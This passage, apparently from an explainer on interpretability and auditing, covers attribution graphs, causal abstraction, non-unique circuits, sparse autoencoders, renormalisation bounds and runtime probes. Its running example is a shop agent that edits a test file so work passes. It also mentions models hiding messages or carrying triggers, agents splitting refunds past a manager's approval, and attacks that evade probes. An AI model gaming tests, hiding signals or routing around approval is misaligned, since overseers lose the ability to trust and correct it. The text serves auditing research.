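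A researcher then groups features with related meanings and similar roles into supernodes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a dictionary of 30 million features. In the terms of causal abstraction, pruning means ignoring variables and grouping means merging them. Labeling a group "Texas" also merges values, because many patterns of activity within the group then count as the same state.

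In their introductory example, a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". The model could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which joined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contained a more direct path, so the two-step account describes only part of the computation.

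To test the account, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

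This is close to an interchange intervention, with Oakland as the source, but the researchers chose the strength of the new features instead of copying their values. Features for places that were not US states sometimes had to be made stronger before the answer changed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit. A high-level model whose "state" variable can take any place as its value would therefore be less accurate than one restricted to states.

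The alignment should also specify the token position of each variable. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the planned last word of the second line were active at the line break before it. Steering those features at the line break changed the last word, but steering them at other tokens had no effect. An alignment that placed "planned rhyme" at the wrong token would have failed these tests, even with the right features.

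In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object that simplified stand-ins for a model import abstractions from the person explaining it, and that readers mistake these for the model's own. Supernodes are open to this objection because a person decides which features to group together. Lindsey and colleagues partly answer it by fixing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so intervening on the Texas group could have failed to change the model's answer. But some of the agreement between graph and experiment is guaranteed because their procedure holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

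The graphs are also limited by their error nodes, which represent the corrections that make the substitute model match the original on one prompt. An error node has no label and no incoming edges, so the graph cannot show where its contribution comes from. The corrected substitute agrees with the original on the unmodified prompt but may respond differently to an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but is less accurate farther away. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond to perturbations.

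Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published examples are successes, chosen for what they revealed, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas example is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can compute an intermediate state without writing it down, but it doesn't establish how often the model does so.

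### Finding circuits in larger models

Circuit discovery takes a lot of computation when the parts are sparse features, because the simplest methods intervene on one candidate connection at a time. Two layers with 16,000 features each have 256 million possible connections between them. Researchers have also used gradient descent to learn an on-off gate for every connection, and this has worked on a model with 13 billion parameters. But it needs a separate parameter for each connection, so large feature dictionaries remain a problem.

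Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace the interventions with regression. They run the model once on each input, save the feature strengths $Z_i$ at an earlier location and $Z_j$ at a later one, and look for a sparse matrix $A$ that predicts the second from the first by minimising

$$\|Z_j - A^\top Z_i\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1.$$

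A nonzero entry in $A$ suggests a connection. On a benchmark of 16 synthetic cases and one real task, this method found circuits about as accurate as those from leading intervention-based methods, with a fraction of the computation. Yin and colleagues ran experiments on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The regression takes less computation but supports a weaker claim. If an unrecorded third feature drives both an earlier and a later feature, the regression can connect the two even though neither affects the other. Yin and colleagues therefore describe the result as a skeleton of dependencies, not an estimate of each connection's causal effect. An auditor could use the skeleton to choose which connections to patch.

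Scoring a discovered circuit against a known one is a sensible test when someone has built the known circuit into the model, but a model that nobody designed may have no single correct circuit.

### Several accounts of one network

Even the addition example can have more than one correct high-level account. Suppose that three hidden units copy $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an output unit adds all three at once. If we align $S = a + b$ with the first two units, the network matches the account under every interchange intervention. The same is true if we instead align $b + c$ with the last two units. Both two-step accounts are therefore abstractions of a network that never adds two of the numbers before the third. Each correctly predicts what happens when we replace the values of its two units with those from another input, but neither shows that the network performs two additions in sequence.

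In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) used simple models and tasks to examine whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence singles out one explanation. According to the summary of their result in Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), neither bottom-up nor top-down methods can single out one explanation, because one algorithm can correspond to many circuits and one circuit to many algorithms.

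The difficulty is worse if the alignment map can take any form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. In general, the researcher can use any invertible function $\phi$, swap some coordinates of $\phi(h)$ between two runs, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to get back an activation. They prove that, with no restriction on $\phi$, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task, provided that interventions use only values that some input produces. The theorem has some further conditions, which they consider reasonable:

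- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the proof works because if an activation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough map can identify that input and compute the value the proposed variable would have. After the swap, the map can return an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the map itself performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

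Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was indirect object identification, a standard test in circuit research. Given "Anna and Tom found a key. Tom gave it to", a model should answer "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. The researchers tried to align this algorithm with open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task. With non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent at every size before training, when the models' weights were still random.

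Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were of the same kind, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The intermediate variables were much easier to find with linear maps in early layers than in the third. With non-linear maps that difference vanished, so the apparent location of a variable depended partly on the map.

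### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Restricting the map does not determine which parts of a network belong to an explanation. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an older language model, for alternative mechanisms for the same task of completing a sentence with the right name. They looked for what they call sheaves, which are sets of connections that can still perform the task when the researcher sets every other connection to zero. This condition is harder to meet than the one for most circuits, where the connections outside the circuit carry activations from another input or an average.

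After the search found a first sheaf, it began again with a penalty for reusing that sheaf's connections. The rest of the objective still rewarded good performance on the task, a small number of connections, and failure on the task when only the unselected connections remained.

| | First sheaf | Second sheaf |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all candidate connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
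| Accuracy on the task | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the remaining connections | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sheaves shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all those in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46, so the real overlap was roughly twice that, though still very small. As they collected more sheaves, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a sheaf with only three connections, and whichever of the three they removed, the search could still find another good sheaf.

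Earlier researchers had found backup components in GPT-2, which stay mostly inactive until someone disables the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their result differs because the alternative mechanisms coexist in normal operation. They propose a theoretical explanation based on superposition, in which many overlapping mechanisms arise naturally in high-dimensional models. In their view, a discovered circuit is still causally relevant, but it is one of many valid mechanisms.

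Removing the first sheaf leaves more than nine tenths of the second in place, since the two share only 96 connections. Yet the connections that remain in the network give 46 per cent accuracy, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two names. The second sheaf evidently works only with the shared connections intact and most of the network silenced. The search, which chooses among more than 30,000 connections, may sometimes assemble a working mechanism from parts that do something else in the intact model. A sheaf's accuracy in isolation cannot rule this out, so patching experiments in the full network are better evidence of what that network does.

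### Narrowing the choice

One response to these results is to restrict the alignment map before looking at the data. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when a researcher has reason to think that a feature is linear. This excludes the most extreme constructions but risks missing features that the model represents nonlinearly, which several studies have found. In some of their experiments, even a linear map scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. A network with random weights is a useful control, because if a map scores as well on that network, its score is not evidence of anything that training produced.

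Testing on new inputs gives a second check, if they differ enough from the training inputs. The non-linear maps still worked on held-out sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing. The maps had learned something about particular names, whereas the proposed algorithm should work for any name. A researcher with such an explanation therefore needs to decide which changes in the input it should hold under, and keep examples of those changes out of the training data.

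Sun and Toneva test whether two models share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to state it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they alter parts of a model that don't affect the behaviour in question, which produces variants with the same interpretation. They check whether the model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Their score, congruity, is near 1 if neither is consistently closer and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants.

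Sun and Toneva first tested the measure on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with each other, while sorting and counting solutions averaged 0.01, so the measure also reflected broad similarities between methods.

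On the name-completion task, congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. Earlier circuit studies had also found different mechanisms in GPT-2 and Pythia. If the measure is reliable, a researcher could study Pythia's 160-million-parameter model and apply her interpretation to the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

This reply partly assumes what Chen and colleagues question. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by altering components outside the circuits that earlier researchers had published. If several circuits perform the task, a component outside one may lie inside another, and altering it could change the interpretation that the variants are supposed to preserve. The measure also assumes that linear structure is the relevant kind, because it compares representations by how well a linear transformation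 converts one into the other.

Non-uniqueness weakens some claims more than others. If an auditor shows that patching a "workarounds" feature makes the shop's agent less likely to edit the test, the claim that the feature helped to steer the choice holds even if a second circuit has the same function. But if the developer claims that no representation of deception influences the agent's closing message, one faithful circuit without such a representation is not enough evidence, because the influence may pass through connections that the circuit leaves out.

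## Discarding detail with a bound on the error

A researcher who explains a network with forty of its features leaves out thousands of others. Interchange interventions can show that the omitted features made little difference on the inputs she tried, but an auditor who worries about rare or adversarial inputs wants to know the most difference they could make on any input. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose to answer this with renormalisation, a family of methods that physicists use to decide which details of a system they can ignore. Greenspan works at Principles of Intelligence, which supports collaborations between AI safety and other fields, and several of the co-authors are theoretical physicists. They call their research agenda scale-aware interpretability. They don't prove a bound for any network or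 claim that networks obey the physics exactly.

### Renormalisation in a row of magnets

Renormalisation relates descriptions of one system at different resolutions. A textbook case is a long row of tiny magnets, called spins, that each point up or down. The coupling $K$ measures how strongly neighbouring spins tend to line up. The field $h$ measures how strongly an outside magnet pulls every spin upwards. Both are measured relative to the disturbance from heat. Let $K = 1$ and $h = 0.01$.

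The physicist first coarse-grains the row by removing every second spin. She sums over both directions that each removed spin could have taken, and works out which coupling and field would give the remaining spins the same statistics as before. She then rescales. The surviving spins are twice as far apart, so she takes that distance as the new unit, and the row looks like the original with a different $K$ and $h$. For a weak field the rules are approximately

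$$\tanh K' = \tanh^2 K, \qquad h' = h\,(1 + \tanh 2K).$$

One step removes half the spins without changing the predictions for the rest. Ignoring the tiny field, spins two places apart in the original row have a correlation of $\tanh^2 1 = 0.58$. After the step, the same two spins are neighbours with a coupling of 0.66, and their correlation, $\tanh 0.66$, is still 0.58.

Over three steps, the coupling falls from 1 to 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11, while the field grows from 0.01 to 0.020, 0.037 and 0.059. After a few more steps, the spins are almost independent, and the field alone determines how they tend to point. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under repeated coarse-graining, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it does neither. A description's cutoff is the finest distance it resolves, which here doubles with every step.

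Which details are relevant therefore depends on what is being measured. Someone checking whether adjacent spins in the original row agree needs the coupling, while someone viewing the row from far away can work with the final field. For neural networks, Greenspan and colleagues would stop coarse-graining at the scale of the behaviour they want to measure, because going further would eventually leave only noise.

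### What the network ignores and what the tool ignores

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish implicit coarse-graining, which a network does itself during training and use, from explicit coarse-graining, which a researcher does afterwards with a tool. Their clearest example of the implicit kind is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. When the noise is strong, only the overall composition is visible. Textures and edges emerge as the noise weakens, so the noise level serves as a scale.

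Language models also seem to represent coarse and fine structure, because topic, speaker and tone stay stable over long passages while grammar and word choice vary from token to token. But nobody trains a language model along an explicit scale, so the relevant scale is harder to identify. Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that every trained network still has an implicit cutoff, because limited data and capacity restrict how much structure it can resolve. They see a sign of this cutoff in the many directions in which activations hardly vary.

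Researchers impose an explicit cutoff when they cluster neurons, keep only the largest principal components of the activations, or choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues want this cutoff to respect the network's implicit one. Suppose the shop agent's model represents every mismatch between an expected and a returned price in the same way. A tool with separate features for mismatches of pence and of pounds would then add a distinction that is absent from the model's computation. A tool can be coarser than the network if it merges only states whose differences don't matter for the behaviour in question.

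### Sparse autoencoders of increasing size

Enlarging a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can split a general feature into more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In one example from Greenspan and colleagues, a feature for "scientist" separates into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The general feature often disappears, in which case the larger dictionary has not simply added detail.

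Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the loss to the sparsity penalty. A comma is a punctuation mark, so an accurate list of its features would include both "punctuation" and "comma". A large dictionary can instead use a single "comma" feature whose direction already includes the punctuation part. This is sparser, so training favours it even if the model itself uses the general concept. The same pressure can produce a "red triangle" feature in place of separate features for colour and shape. Bussmann and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues, who found that when a dictionary was doubled in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's features represented new concepts.

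Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it appears to cover. Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "her" and "girl" and on names such as Lily and Sue. In one with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate feature responded to that name instead. An auditor who used the general feature to find female characters would miss Lily, although the model still treats the name as female.

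Reconstruction error doesn't reveal such a hole. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove this for a parent feature and a child feature with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of length 1. Suppose the child never occurs without the parent, as "Lily" never occurs without "female name". The autoencoder computes two strengths,

$$z_1 = \max(0,\, (f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot h), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\, f_2 \cdot h),$$

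and rebuilds the activation as $z_1 f_1 + z_2 (f_2 + \delta f_1)$, where $\delta$ between 0 and 1 is the degree of absorption. When only the parent is present, the strengths are 1 and 0 and the result is $f_1$. When both are present, the strengths are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the result is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. At $\delta = 1$, the parent feature is inactive whenever the child is present, so the autoencoder uses one active feature where the model has two.

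Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, change what training rewards. Bussmann and colleagues arrange the features in order and require several nested dictionaries, made up of the first $m$ features for different values of $m$, to reconstruct the activation separately. Leaving out an auxiliary term, training minimises

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|h - D_m(z_1, \dots, z_m)\|_2^2.$$

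In the example with a parent and a child, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent feature. When both features are present, it reconstructs $(1-\delta) f_1$ and misses $\delta f_1 + f_2$, for a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. This error is lowest when $\delta$ is 0, so a hole in the parent feature now increases the error. Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known tree of features. An ordinary autoencoder's parent feature did not activate when a child was active, while the Matryoshka version recovered directions close to the true ones.

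On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the Matryoshka version had less absorption, and its features worked better for detecting or erasing concepts. But it reconstructed activations slightly less accurately, so a researcher who compared the two versions only on reconstruction would have chosen the one with more absorption.

Matryoshka autoencoders offer several resolutions at once, but the researcher either fixes the dictionary sizes in advance or draws them at random during training, so the method doesn't show which resolution matches the model's own. Another design, which picks features greedily one after another, also finds coarse features before fine ones, and Greenspan and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the order is intrinsic to the representations. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both designs favour features that explain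 a lot on their own, and those tend to be general.

*Tree SAE* (2026) goes further and builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. A gate ties the activation of each child feature to its parent's, and the training loss requires the two to contribute jointly to the reconstruction. This design will help an auditor if the model's concepts form a tree, but it could impose one where none exists. An autoencoder may also miss features that exist. Theorists have argued that sparse coding can in principle recover features in superposition, but *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a null result, which it presents as a measure of how far practice falls short of the theory.

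### From a list of features to a bound

The procedure Greenspan and colleagues have in mind takes a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables, each with an error budget. Observables are measurable behaviours that coarse-graining should preserve. For the shop's agent, the features might be the 16,000 in an autoencoder's dictionary just before the edit. The observable could be the probability that the agent names the test file as the one to change, with an error budget of 5 percentage points.

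The procedure should return a smaller set of features, perhaps forty, ranked by relevance, and a bound on how much all the others can affect the observable. Interpretability tools can already produce short ranked lists, but not the bound. Greenspan and colleagues observe that current tools are designed for accurate reconstruction or for features that people can understand, and neither goal limits the effect of whatever the tool missed.

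They call the property that would supply such a limit separation of scales. Split an activation into a part $c$ that the description keeps and a part $r$ that it discards, and let $X(c, r)$ be the observable. One way to write the condition is

$$|X(c, r) - X(c, r')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } c \in C \text{ and all } r, r' \in R.$$

$C$ is the class of situations that the guarantee covers, $R$ is the range over which the discarded part may vary, and $\varepsilon$ is the error budget. In the example, varying the other 15,960 features within $R$ could not move the probability by more than 5 points. A claim that omits $C$ or $R$ is incomplete, because almost any network will produce bad outputs if someone sets its activations to absurd values.

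Greenspan and colleagues compare this with causal abstraction, to which renormalisation would add an explicit scale and a numerical error. They also want the condition to hold at each of many successive levels, so that someone who knows the coarse variables at any level learns almost nothing more about the observable from the finer ones. The row of magnets meets this condition exactly, since anyone who knows the directions of the surviving spins can learn nothing more about them from the removed ones.

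The paper's title refers to worst-case guarantees. Its authors would prefer a strict limit on every discarded component, but a footnote describes the version they consider achievable as probabilistic. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, a report on a workshop that Principles of Intelligence held in April 2026, describes the aim as high-confidence statistical guarantees. How much weaker such a guarantee is than a worst-case one depends on what happens in the rare exceptions it allows.

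### One per cent of the variance

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and an auditor records 100 inputs. On half of them $a$ is 10 and on the other half it is −10. On 99 of them $b$ is either 0.1 or −0.1, but on the remaining input it is 10. The variance of $a$ is 100 and the variance of $b$ is about 1. If the auditor keeps $a$ and discards $b$, her description explains 99 per cent of the total variance.

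She uses it to calculate a safety score, $s = 0.1a + 0.5b$, and reviews any input that scores above 3.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Score without $b$ | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical input | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Rare input | 10 | 10 | 1 | 6 |

Discarding $b$ shifts the score by 0.05 on a typical input and by 5 on the rare one, which she should have reviewed. The average shift over the 100 inputs is 0.1, so the description meets an error budget of 0.1 on average but exceeds it by a factor of 50 in the worst case.

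Explained variance hides this because it averages over inputs and doesn't measure how heavily the score depends on each number. It does support a statistical claim. If $b$ has a variance of 1, then by Chebyshev's inequality $b$ can be 10 or more from its mean on at most one input in a hundred. But this bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds one of the rare inputs and sends it every time.

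To get a worst-case bound, the auditor needs to know that the shift, $0.5|b|$, is small for every input in the class. She could prove that $|b|$ never exceeds 0.2, which would limit the shift to 0.1. Or she could use a score that puts a weight of only 0.01 on $b$, so that even the rare input shifts it by no more than 0.1. With many discarded dimensions, the same reasoning gives

$$|w_r \cdot r| \le \|w_r\|\,\|r\|,$$

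where $w_r$ contains the score's weights on the discarded part.

This is easy for a linear probe that reads the same layer, but most behaviours that matter depend on what later layers do with $r$. The bound must then replace the weight with the largest amplification those layers can produce. Multiplying the layers' individual limits gives a crude upper bound on that amplification. If each of 20 layers could at most double a change, the product would be about a million, which is correct but too loose to be useful. A useful proof would have to show that the layers cannot all amplify the same change.

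Greenspan and colleagues use the physics term "dangerously irrelevant" for a variable like $b$. Such a feature shrinks under coarse-graining, but its fluctuations still have a definite effect on large-scale behaviour.

### What the agenda builds on

Much of the theory that Greenspan and colleagues survey concerns kernels, which measure how similarly a network treats two inputs. Researchers can break a kernel down into patterns called modes, each with an eigenvalue that indicates its importance, and coarse-grain it by dropping the modes with the smallest eigenvalues. Howard and colleagues found a principled cutoff for Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model that very wide networks approach in a certain limit. They compare each eigenvalue with the noise variance divided by the number of training examples. With a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 examples, the cutoff is 0.001, and the model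 can learn almost nothing from the data about modes with eigenvalues far below that. They can calculate how removing those modes changes the effective noise, and on many real datasets their method predicts how prediction error falls with more data.

In this case the data determine the cutoff, so the researcher doesn't have to guess it. But these models do not learn new features the way language models do. Other researchers in the survey have begun to extend such theories to narrower networks and to feature learning, often using linear networks or networks with only a few layers.

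Another line of work starts from artificial data with a known hierarchy. In the random hierarchy model, a top-level symbol expands into lower-level symbols by fixed rules until it becomes a sequence of tokens. Researchers trained networks on such sequences and found that a limited training set restricts the range over which a network responds to correlations, as if it had a shorter context window. They can derive this implicit cutoff. Sclocchi and colleagues used the same model to predict that when noise is added to an example and a diffusion model then removes it, the chance of recovering the original class drops abruptly at a critical amount of noise. They confirmed this on real data.

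The survey makes a good case that networks coarse-grain but, as Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge, offers much less on tools that do so explicitly and faithfully. In one of the earliest attempts to connect the fields, Mehta and Schwab argued in 2014 that an older type of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine, performs a form of renormalisation. But later researchers found that, without further assumptions, its representations don't always capture the large-scale features that physicists look for.

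Greenspan and colleagues first want a toy model of renormalisation, a small setting in which researchers know the true hierarchy and can prove that fine detail has a bounded effect. They then want a general tool that extracts descriptions at adjustable scales from real models. Their precedent is superposition, where a 2022 study of toy models led to the wide use of sparse autoencoders in under a year. This shows that theory can quickly produce a useful tool, but it is less encouraging about guarantees, since Greenspan and colleagues themselves object in their appendix that autoencoders may omit important features and need not reflect what causes the model's behaviour.

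Principles of Intelligence has since set up a research division to pursue the work, and announced the division in *Introducing PIRAMID*. A later update, *PIRAMID progress and plans*, reports on the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one input would change a network's output on another. In small networks trained on modular addition, the kernel's leading modes matched the features that the known algorithm uses. Removing the corresponding directions from the weights reduced accuracy far more than removing an equal number of random ones. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the modes matched grammatical features better than principal components did.

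The same group generates artificial datasets with a built-in hierarchy and trains networks on them. Probes recovered the hidden variables more easily from a network's activations than from the raw input, though the advantage was smaller for the coarser variables. The group hopes to turn such data into a benchmark for interpretability tools within the next year. Because the correct hierarchy is known, the benchmark could show whether a tool finds it, which would be clearly better than judging features by eye. So far these results concern finding features, and none of them puts a bound on the effect of what a tool discards.

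### Where the analogy may fail

Physicists rely on the obvious neighbours in a row of spins when they decide what to merge. A network has no comparable layout, because reordering the neurons in an MLP, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, and an attention head can connect distant tokens directly. Greenspan and colleagues answer that nearness can have other meanings, such as the distance between tokens or the similarity of two inputs under a kernel. They add that in physics many different schemes lead to the same large-scale theory, so the choice may not have to be exact.

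The method of discarding detail must be reasonable, though, as an example from Greenspan and colleagues shows. If a physicist removes spins from a two-dimensional grid in the same simple way as from a one-dimensional row, she gets an exact description in which distant spins interact. If she then deletes those long-range interactions to keep the description manageable, it no longer preserves her measurements exactly. A network's coarse description could fail in the same way, and Greenspan and colleagues concede that a badly chosen notion of distance would undermine the guarantees they want. They also don't yet know what should replace the rescaling step, since a network has no units of length to adjust.

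*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. The paper merges 500 neurons into 250 blocks and tracks how two coupling numbers change. In a magnet, a symmetry between up and down separates the effect of temperature from that of an outside field. Networks have no such symmetry, so the paper identifies its two modes by how closely they align with quantities the experimenter controls. This is a sensible substitute, but it makes the interpretation depend on which quantities the experimenter chose to control.

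A more serious worry for safety is that the discarded detail may include the behaviour an auditor most wants to find. For example, a model could hide a message in apparently random tokens or respond to a trigger that appears in no test. Greenspan and colleagues regard this as a reason for their agenda, because a proof of separation would rule out such effects on the chosen observable. If discarding fine detail changed the observable, they would look for a mistaken scale, a badly placed cutoff, a poor measure of relevance or a dangerously irrelevant feature.

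That reply works only for observables that someone has named. A bound on the probability of editing a test file doesn't cover the agent's closing message to the programmer, and "deception" has to be defined as a number before anyone can bound it. The probabilistic version is weaker still, because the small fraction of inputs it exempts could be the rare and dangerous ones. The April workshop included one possible complement, a method from particle physics that looks for rare signals without a description of them in advance. Its developers hope to use it to spot unusual internal states in deployed language models. In the example above, an alarm on unusual values of $b$ would have caught the rare input, but it would not have bounded the error on inputs that didn't trigger it.

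Nobody has yet derived such a bound for a frontier model. Greenspan and colleagues expect separation of scales to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They accept that a general tool may be too expensive for the largest systems, that guarantees may weaken outside idealised settings, and that some cases may allow no worst-case guarantee. They argue that even a weak or conjectural separation would help limit how much dangerous behaviour could be hidden in fine detail. That is plausible for a developer deciding where to look next, but an outsider would have less reason to rely on the conjecture, because it could fail on the very input she is worried about.

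Before they can prove a proposed separation, researchers can test it by changing the discarded directions and measuring how far the observable moves. A single large shift refutes the claim, but small shifts support it only for the changes tested. Researchers should therefore search for the change within $R$ that moves the observable most, as well as sampling at random. Even a thorough search gives only a lower bound on the worst error, but a guarantee requires an upper bound.

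## From one model to a running system

A proof that a model stays within an error budget would cover that model on a stated class of inputs. Once the model runs as an agent, its inputs depend on what its tools return, what it wrote earlier and, increasingly, what other agents send it. An auditor who understands the model well must still determine how much of that understanding applies to the system.

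### What the system contains

The shop's agent was a small system, with one model and its tools. Larger systems add other agents and a memory that holds more than the model can take in at once. They may also run for days and produce transcripts of many millions of tokens.

Write $c^i_t$ for the text that agent $i$ has in front of it at step $t$, $a^i_t$ for the action it takes, and $e_t$ for the state of everything outside the models, such as files and servers. One step of a system with $n$ agents is then

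$$a^i_t \sim M(c^i_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = E(e_t, a^1_t, \dots, a^n_t), \qquad c^i_{t+1} = U_i(c^i_t, a^i_t, e_{t+1}).$$

$M$ is the model, which picks actions with some randomness. $E$ is the rule for how actions change the environment, and $U_i$ determines what agent $i$ sees next, including what it keeps from earlier steps. Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs describe $M$ but not $E$ or $U_i$.

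In this scheme, one agent can influence another only by changing something in the environment that the other later reads. Two agents are therefore connected whenever one can write to a place the other can read, whether or not anyone intended it as a channel.

### The composition argument

An auditor might reason like this:

1. I understand each agent.
2. I know how the agents are connected.
3. Therefore I understand the system.

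Whether this works depends on what "understand" means. If she knew how the model responds to every possible context, and knew $E$ and every $U_i$ exactly, she could in principle simulate the system step by step and calculate how likely each outcome is. But nobody knows a language model that well, so in practice the first premise means only that each agent behaved acceptably on a set of test inputs and the auditor's tools found nothing worrying. The conclusion doesn't follow from that weaker premise.

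Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve any refund above £100. One agent reads complaints and files a separate request for each damaged item, because the accounts software accepts only one item at a time. A second agent approves valid requests up to £100 and sends larger ones to the manager. A third pays whatever the second approves. A customer reports five broken lamps at £90 each. The first agent files five requests, the second approves them all, and the third pays out £450 without the manager knowing.

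Each agent followed its instructions and would pass inspection. A search of their activations for a plan to avoid the manager would correctly find nothing. The shop's policy concerns the total refund, which none of the three agents handles. The auditor could have predicted this failure by working through the three sets of instructions together. She missed it because she checked each agent against its own instructions without checking the group against the policy.

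Real systems are harder to check in this way because the agents' outputs become each other's inputs. An inspection covers only some contexts, and messages from other agents may fall well outside them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They expect errors that are acceptable in one agent to compound across a network, and groups to develop goals or capabilities that no single member has. Their report is mainly a taxonomy, and they note that groups of advanced agents were still rare at the time.

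### Probes on user traffic

Developers can also watch a system while it runs instead of inferring its behaviour from its parts. Probes add little computation because they read activations the model already produces. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since used their findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini.

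Long prompts were the main difficulty. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. A harmful request of 90 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code makes up only a ten-thousandth of the tokens averaged, and this probe missed 99 per cent of attacks in long prompts. A probe can use the highest-scoring tokens instead, but among 900,000 harmless tokens a few are likely to score highly by chance. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests a design that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages.

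| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
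| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model monitor. These error rates come from test sets and may differ on live traffic. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Among a million short requests with 100 attacks, the probe would flag about 91 attacks and 7,000 harmless requests, so only one alarm in 78 would be real. A developer therefore needs a further check on the requests the probe flags, and the order in which monitors run affects cost and accuracy.

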